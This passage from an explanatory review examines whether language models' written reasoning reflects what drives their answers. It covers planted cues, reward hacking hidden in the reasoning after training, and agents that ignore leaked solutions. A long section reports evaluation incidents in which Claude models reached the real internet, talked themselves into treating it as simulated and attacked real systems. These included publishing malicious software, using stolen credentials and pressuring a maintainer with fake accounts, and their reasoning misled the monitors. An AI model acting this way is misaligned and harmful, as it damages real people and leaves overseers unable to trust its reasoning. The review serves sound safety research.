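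Models also settle on an answer at different points in their reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located the single sentence that most raised a model's confidence in its answer. It came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B, and 43% to 68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b, the model used in the grid world. They describe the change as sharp, while Okcu and colleagues found a gradual one. The choice of cases may partly explain this difference, because Scalena and colleagues kept only reasoning that raised the model's confidence by at least half.

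The researchers then tested whether the later text mattered by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and forcing an answer. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its answer in 95% of cases when the changes came after the key sentence and 61% when they came before it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers removed the later text when they changed the earlier numbers, so the model could not use it to recover. The later text still has some influence, since changes to its numbers overturned 28% of the answers when half were changed.

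In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer was already prominent in the model's internal activity and whether it had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. The researchers interpret 58.0% of the mismatches as text written after the model had settled on its answer.

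Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave 7.8 percentage points higher accuracy than cutting it off at a random step. This comparison is not very informative, since a random cut may come before the model has worked out the answer. A stronger test was to replace the text of these steps with text from elsewhere. This left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

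The word "performative" suggests a show for an audience, which none of these experiments tested. A person who is sure of an answer may also write out the working and check it. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later text as useless, because they measured only its effect on a forced answer. That text might also affect the model's confidence or its replies to later questions.

### Recovering from planted errors

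A model can use the reasoning after a planted error to correct it only if that reasoning affects the answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested whether nine open-weight reasoning models could correct such errors. They took problems that every model had solved, cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points and inserted a disturbance. Some disturbances were errors, such as a false mathematical fact or a wrong step, and others were irrelevant, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued reasoning, eight times for each case.

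For most models and disturbances, more than half of the eight attempts almost always reached the right answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often, and early disturbances did more harm than late ones. Two of the largest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps with some of the models' own reasoning in between.

Revision works as it should when the model encounters a false statement in its own reasoning, compares it with the problem and replaces it. In one example, a model read a false rule about multiplying by 9, wrote that this was "not quite right" and went back to the problem statement. The test probably makes recovery look easier than it usually is, because the models could solve every problem and another model had written the errors. A model may find it harder to notice a mistake that comes from its own misunderstanding.

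Von Recum and colleagues consider expressions of doubt, such as "wait", central to recovery, and the models expressed them more often after the disturbances. When the researchers instead paraphrased the reasoning so far in a more assertive style, the models expressed less doubt afterwards and made more mistakes than after any other change. For three of the models, the reasoning also became about 60% shorter, so a general drop in checking could explain the mistakes.

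A direct test suggests that doubt plays a smaller role. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after a disturbance raised the recovery rate by up to 20.5 percentage points when the disturbance was the start of unrelated reasoning, but by about 1 point or less when it was a false fact. The models already recovered from most false facts, so they had little room to improve.

Further reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, but Zhou and colleagues found that this was uncommon. They took 379 points at which their 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. The model kept the right answer all four times at 348 of these points, and accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. A few problems accounted for most of the losses.

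Zhou and colleagues also explain why long reasoning can look more harmful than it is. Accuracy among the unfinished attempts fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens because the model finished easy problems first, which left the harder ones. In the attempts that were still running, continued reasoning raised accuracy by 8.5 points, so the model corrected more answers than it spoiled.

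## Influences on an answer that the written reasoning leaves out

A model can base its choice on something its written reasoning never mentions. Suppose it takes an umbrella because the user said that sensible people carry one, but its reasoning discusses only the clouds. The action fits every belief stated in the reasoning, so comparing the action with those beliefs would reveal no belief-action gap.

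### Planting a cue

To detect such an omission, researchers have to know what influenced the answer, so they plant the influence themselves:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a cue that points to one of the wrong options.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

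If a model answers B to a chemistry question without a cue and C with it, the cue probably caused the switch. Written reasoning that supports C using only chemistry leaves out this probable cause.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a way to test whether models' written reasoning mentions the cues that influence their answers. They put the right answers to the sample questions in the same position, or attributed a suggested answer to an expert, and found that the models followed these cues without mentioning them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, paraphrased it or added mistakes to it. They found that how much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied widely between tasks.

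Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested six kinds of cue on two reasoning models. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome modestly increased how often the models mentioned the cues, but the improvement then stopped. When such training led a model to exploit the cues more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

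Young tested the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where one of the five cues that added text caused a model to switch its answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the cue 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it. The table compares two ways of counting acknowledgements.

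| Cue | Switches | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Answer the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |

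The keyword count included any reasoning with a phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The reasoning therefore nearly always mentioned the professor, but often gave another reason for the answer. Differences in cues and judging also affect comparisons between studies. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier 39%, perhaps because the new cues were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed.

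Some switches may also have happened by chance, with no influence to mention in the reasoning. In the sixth condition, Young added no text and only moved the wrong option to position A. The models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3.1%, which gives a rough upper limit for chance. If 186 of the 650 switches towards a supposed earlier answer happened by chance, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50%, compared with 35.5% for all 650. The same correction would make little difference for cues that caused more switches.

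People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the cue. A keyword search found mentions of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Preferences in emails and notes

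Models that work as agents also pick up cues from the emails and files they read. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions with two opposing sides, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees. The context showed which side the user preferred, either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails and browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

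The researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. Let f be the share of answers that follow the preference, and v the share of those whose reasoning records the decision. The share of all answers that follow the preference without recording the decision is then:

unrecorded share = f(1 − v)

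If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision, the unrecorded share is 20%.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. They also recorded it less often when the preference came from a tool result than when it came from a user message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models recorded the decision less often for user messages.

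Across the four conditions, 43% to 58% of answers matched the preference. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since there were only two sides to choose from. The researchers excluded cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue, but this doesn't prove that the cue caused the later answer. Coincidences could also account for part of the difference between tools and messages, because when models follow a cue less often, a larger share of their matches will be accidental.

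### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

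*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If training penalizes a model for describing a shortcut in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. Taking it without mentioning it still earns the reward if the solution passes, so training can reinforce that behavior.

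Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and that their number rose in line with the features of the solutions:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

In this example, someone who read only the reasoning would find 10% fewer shortcuts mentioned and 61% fewer hacking-related terms, and would conclude that the penalty was working. Checking the solutions would reveal 26 more shortcuts. The hacking-related terms may have fallen further than the mentions because the model went from discussing a shortcut at length to mentioning it once.

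In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Reasoning that contradicts or does not support the answer

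A model's written reasoning can make a good case for an answer while omitting what caused it. Finding the omission requires evidence beyond the text and the answer, such as an experiment that changes the suspected cause. A reader can find two other faults just by comparing the reasoning with the answer. The reasoning may contradict the answer, as when a model writes that the day will be dry and the umbrella should stay at home, but then takes the umbrella. It may also fail to support the answer, as when the model writes only that spring weather is changeable before taking the umbrella.

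In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's reasoning fails to support its answer, across six languages. They gave six Llama and Qwen models factual questions about history, politics and similar subjects, removed the final answer from each response and translated the rest into English where necessary. Another model then read the reasoning and chose the answer it supported, or marked it as inconclusive. The table shows the percentage of cases where this result differed from the original model's answer.

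| Language | Average of six models | Lowest to highest | Average when the model's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4 | 0.9–3.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish | 3.1 | 1.7–4.2 | 12.3 |
| Ukrainian | 3.6 | 2.3–4.9 | 13.9 |
| Arabic | 4.9 | 3.2–6.1 | 18.2 |
| Hindi | 6.2 | 3.2–8.0 | 21.4 |
| Korean | 10.9 | 8.5–13.3 | 22.5 |

The researchers say that, at the highest rate for Korean, the reasoning contradicts the answer in one response in eight, but their measure also includes inconclusive reasoning. Unsupported claims and ambiguous facts were the most common faults they found, ahead of illogical leaps. The higher rates for wrong answers may reflect uncertainty, since a model that doesn't know the answer may write something vague and then guess.

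The model that judged the reasoning agreed with human annotators on only 15 of 24 test cases, so the rates are imprecise and many of the mismatches could be the judge's mistakes. Translation errors could also have raised the rates for every language except English.

### What incomplete reasoning can still reveal

Supporters of monitoring reply that written reasoning can be useful even if incomplete, especially when a task cannot be done without it. He, Fan and colleagues proved that long serial calculations depend on the text. Switching to a professor's answer takes no calculation, so hint experiments may be weak evidence about harmful actions that need many steps of planning.

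*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that the written reasoning affects the answer. The researchers asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted text into the reasoning that decided to leave out an obvious name, here Einstein, and gave hatred of humans as the reason, so anyone reading the reasoning could see why the name was missing. The share of lists that included the obvious item fell from over 99% to 26.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and to about 8% for two Qwen models.

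Asking the models afterwards was much less informative. When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models gave the inserted reason in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases. With a milder reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, the rates were 14.2% to 70.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 35.3% for the milder reason may be misleadingly low, because the researchers asked the question even when the item was on the list, which happened 43.6% of the time. Among the lists that left it out, the rate could have been as high as 63%.

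*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes a stress test on science questions in which monitoring the reasoning kept recall above 95%, even against automatically generated ways of hiding information. Gema and colleagues found that monitoring the reasoning helped much less with preferences, which a model can follow without much step-by-step work. Their monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer raised the AUROC by only 0.010 to 0.019 when the preference was in the user's message, and had no detectable effect when the preference came from a tool.

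A mention of a shortcut is also stronger evidence that the model used one than the lack of a mention is that it didn't. Suppose 10% of solutions use a shortcut, and the reasoning never mentions one that wasn't used. At the omission rate from the end of Google's run (36.4%), a solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut still has a 3.9% chance of using one, compared with 1.2% at the start. Over several solutions that use shortcuts, though, the reasoning will probably mention at least one. If each omission is independent, the chance that it mentions none of five shortcuts is 0.364⁵, or about 0.6%.

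The argument that models need to write out their reasoning weakens as they learn to do more without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether models benefit from filler tokens, which contain no reasoning but give them extra room to compute. Filler raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on one task from 51.0% to 61.7%. GPT-5.5 already answered 98.5% of multiplication problems correctly without filler, and 100% with it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. The proof by He, Fan and colleagues assumes a fixed depth, so it may not apply to such a model.

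## Evidence that agents noticed during tasks and then set aside

In most experiments so far, researchers planted the evidence and chose the moment of decision. In 2026, several Claude models came across evidence that nobody had planted, during tasks that took 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

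### A false assurance in the prompt

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents that occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The company found a fourth incident in August. The prompts described a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the models could look, but a configuration error had left the internet connection open.

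The assurance made some mistakes reasonable. Designers of these exercises often add realistic details, so a real-looking website is only weak evidence of a real one. Suppose the prompt leaves a model 99% sure (odds of 99 to 1) that everything it can reach is simulated. The model then keeps meeting signs that are five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Under Bayes' rule, each sign divides the odds by five, so they fall to about 20 to 1 after one sign, 4 to 1 after two and 0.8 to 1 after three, when the model should think it is probably on the real internet.

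This calculation assumes that the signs are independent. A perfect replica of the internet would explain all of them at once, but hardly anyone would build one for an exercise, so a model should give that explanation a low probability from the start.

### From "the REAL internet" back to a simulation

Claude Mythos 5 correctly recognised that the company in its exercise was fictional. It then reached the real internet and planned to publish malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. At its 81st action, it met a bot check on the registration page and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It added that publishing the software on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay".

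The agent then decided that it was in a simulation after all, because it didn't recognise the authorities that certified its secure connections and because the systems gave the year as 2026. The authorities were genuine and the year was correct. A correct date is at least as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, so it was not evidence of a simulation.

Mythos 5 eventually published the software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model thought the security scanners among them were scripted actors in the exercise, and it used login details from one scanner to enter a security company's database.

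Anthropic tested this reasoning in a much longer assessment published in September. The researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, the model had clearly treated 1% of the results as signs of a real system, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

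The comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies answered a direct question, whereas the original model had to raise the issue on its own. The original model's prompt also said there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to lean towards thinking it was in a simulation, and the copies hadn't read this. Showing the copies the prompt along with each result would reveal how much of the difference the prompt explains.

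The change in the model's belief during the run is harder to excuse. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400, even though signs of a real network kept arriving. It jumped to about 40% after the second compaction, which automatically shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. The model's own accumulated text had probably helped sustain its belief that it was not affecting real systems, much as a long debate shifted GPT-5's stated positions.

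Questions about the plan also moved the belief. Asked at action 81 for the probability that its target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. Asked why it was continuing at 5%, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, without any new evidence. Let p be the probability that the target is real, B the benefit of continuing if it is simulated, and H the harm of attacking it if it is real. Continuing is the best response only if:

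(1 − p)B > pH

With a 5% chance of harm, this allows a harm of up to 19 times the benefit, and with a 1% chance it allows up to 99 times, so the revision made the same action much easier to justify. When the model had admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it then said it was certain there was none in 56% of cases. It stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

### Whether the belief in a simulation mattered

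If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed its target was simulated, evidence against that belief should have changed its actions. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run from action 67, just before the model committed to its plan, with clearer signs the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as before. In one, it wrote that it was looking at either the real library or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

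A line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet had a much stronger effect. The model never uploaded the software by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its belief therefore influenced its actions, but only when it had almost no doubt left. By the inequality above, a model that continues until p is close to 1 must give very little weight to harm. Anthropic calls this recklessness and distinguishes it from biased reasoning. In decision theory terms, recklessness is a fault in the model's values, while biased reasoning is a fault in its beliefs.

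The model's own recent activity also affected whether it stopped. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

The researchers also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. For 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning called the environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real. These tools can invent content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model had unstated doubts. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for systems that really were simulated.

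### The run that stopped

An unreleased research model reached the internet after its target machine shut down automatically. Unlike Mythos 5, it tested whether the internet was real, and after deliberating for about 50,000 tokens, it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while another copy that judged the same evidence out of context treated 66% as real. The model then broke into a neighbouring system, which it took for another competitor's target. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

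In July, Anthropic described this as the behaviour it most wanted to see and noted that it came from the newest of the three models. In the September replays, the researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the company. It backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which made the original behaviour look more like luck. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of the runs would end within about 120 actions. Many would go on much longer if a model that continues once is likely to continue again.

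The research model did act on its belief about the target. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it backed off in every replay. It never backed off when the statement said that the internet was simulated, or when a fictitious name replaced the company's. Its main fault was how it reached the belief, whereas Mythos 5 also did little about its doubts. The research model may also have continued partly because it had no way to quit. When it had a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target.

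In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. The model wrote that the website was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It acted because it believed it had permission, not because it believed it was in a simulation, and it almost never questioned that permission in its reasoning. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had none. In replays, a record showing that the company was years old barely changed how often the model engaged with the site (67%, against 69% without the record). A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the user's turn cut it to zero.

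### Operational failure or biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. The company had given the models false information, and they had "arguably reasonably" concluded that real systems were simulated. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes a similar view from Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that these incidents and those at other companies had a lack of monitoring in common.

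Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, already listed motivated reasoning and recklessness as likely causes, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded the evidence. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased in favour of continuing the task. It also accepted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. The replays, the out-of-context judgements and the contradictory answers all provided evidence that didn't depend on taking the written reasoning at face value.

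The false assurance explains why the models began by assuming a simulation. It is a weaker excuse once a model has found a working internet connection, which contradicts part of the prompt. It doesn't excuse Mythos 5 for continuing without any systematic check after writing that a real attack would be wrong, and it hardly excuses Opus 4.7, which accepted that its target was real.

The same behaviour occurred in a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project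 and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated, and often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

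The two readings are compatible. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but it now also advises testers to phrase limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies after a model finds a connection that shows the statement "You do not have internet access" to be false.

Anthropic found no single cause of the bias in training. Many of its training tasks are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that a task is simulated whenever they are unsure. Anthropic had also left some training on respecting boundaries out of the final Mythos 5. A version with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In a simulated exercise like the original ones, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the later Opus 5 and Mythos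 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are hard to interpret because models that concluded the exercise was a simulation were correct.

Anthropic was investigating its own models and used other models to grade most of the responses, so an outside check would be valuable. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate with access to transcripts and staff, but had published no findings on these incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review from October, covers a different document and is based only on that document.

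### Solutions left in plain view

In April 2026, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues reported in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* that agents often did not use information that would have solved their whole task. The researchers placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) and AppWorld (everyday jobs such as managing email and calendars). In the first two, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command described in the help text as returning the complete solution.

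Each agent tried each task ten times. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of attempts in which the solution appeared on the agent's screen, and the second is the percentage in which the agent opened, ran or otherwise referred to it in a command.

| | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning, trained further on terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2 / 37.1 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 79.7 / 50.3 |
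| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2 / 17.4 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 93.9 / 14.8 |
| AppWorld | 97.5 / 0.5 | 100.0 / 0.3 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most trials. That is clearly true of AppWorld and SWE-Bench, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and the Command A model used the solution in about 63% of the attempts in which it appeared.

"Discovered" also means only that the text appeared. The AppWorld prompt required agents to read the help text before starting, so the high rates there don't show that they noticed the command. In one transcript, gpt-oss-120b copied "solution" into a list of the available apps and moved on to the phone app.

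Several factors changed how often agents used the solutions:

- With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b went from using 18% of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench to using 46%. On AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every level.
- An instruction to explore and to examine every file raised its use of solutions on Terminal-Bench from 23.1% of attempts to 37.1%.
- A file-editing tool lowered use in all four comparisons on SWE-Bench, in one case from 16.0% to 8.4%, although agents with the tool completed more tasks. The researchers suggest that agents start editing at once instead of looking around.
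- Further training on AppWorld's own tasks produced a model that completed more of them than the model trained on terminal tasks (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%).

The file's name made little difference, even when the name was an instruction to read the file first. But the agents could use the solutions. When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b as the file appeared and asked whether anything it had observed could be relevant, its use of the file rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. An instruction to find and run the file raised its use to 95.0%.

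### Whether ignoring a leaked solution is proper conduct

Developers try to train models not to take shortcuts, so an agent might be right to leave alone an answer key it finds. Engländer and colleagues tested this explanation by having GLM-4.7 review what each agent wrote in the three turns after an unused solution appeared. No agent expressed suspicion of a trap, and on AppWorld, fewer than 1% said they preferred their own approach. On that benchmark, gpt-oss-120b did not mention 78.3% of the solutions it left unused, and it mentioned another 21.0% without investigating them.

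A model's failure to mention something in its written reasoning is weak evidence, because that reasoning can leave out what influenced its choice. Differences between benchmarks are more informative. If gpt-oss-120b had a firm rule against using leaked solutions, it should have followed that rule everywhere, but it used 46% of the leaked solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench and under 1% on AppWorld. The model might have taken the instruction to examine every file on Terminal-Bench as permission, but it still used the solution in 23.1% of attempts when that instruction was absent.

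The objection still limits what the study can show, because using the solution is the best response only for an agent that values finishing the task by any available means. A cleaner test would hide useful information that no one could object to using, such as a note that a contact's phone number has changed.

### Explained away or never taken up

Mythos 5 formed a correct suspicion, wrote it down and then replaced it, as GPT-4 did with its predictions in the matrix game. Most of the AppWorld agents failed before they had a belief to set aside, because they gave no sign of having inferred that the command would help. The contrast is only partial, because Mythos 5 also passed over some of the evidence in its reasoning, and in replays it carried on after acknowledging that the target might be real.

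The two failures also look different to someone monitoring the written reasoning. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because it accepted the model's argument that the situation was a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. On AppWorld, GLM-4.7's reasoning didn't mention 99.6% of the solutions it left unused, so a monitor that read only the reasoning could not have detected them.
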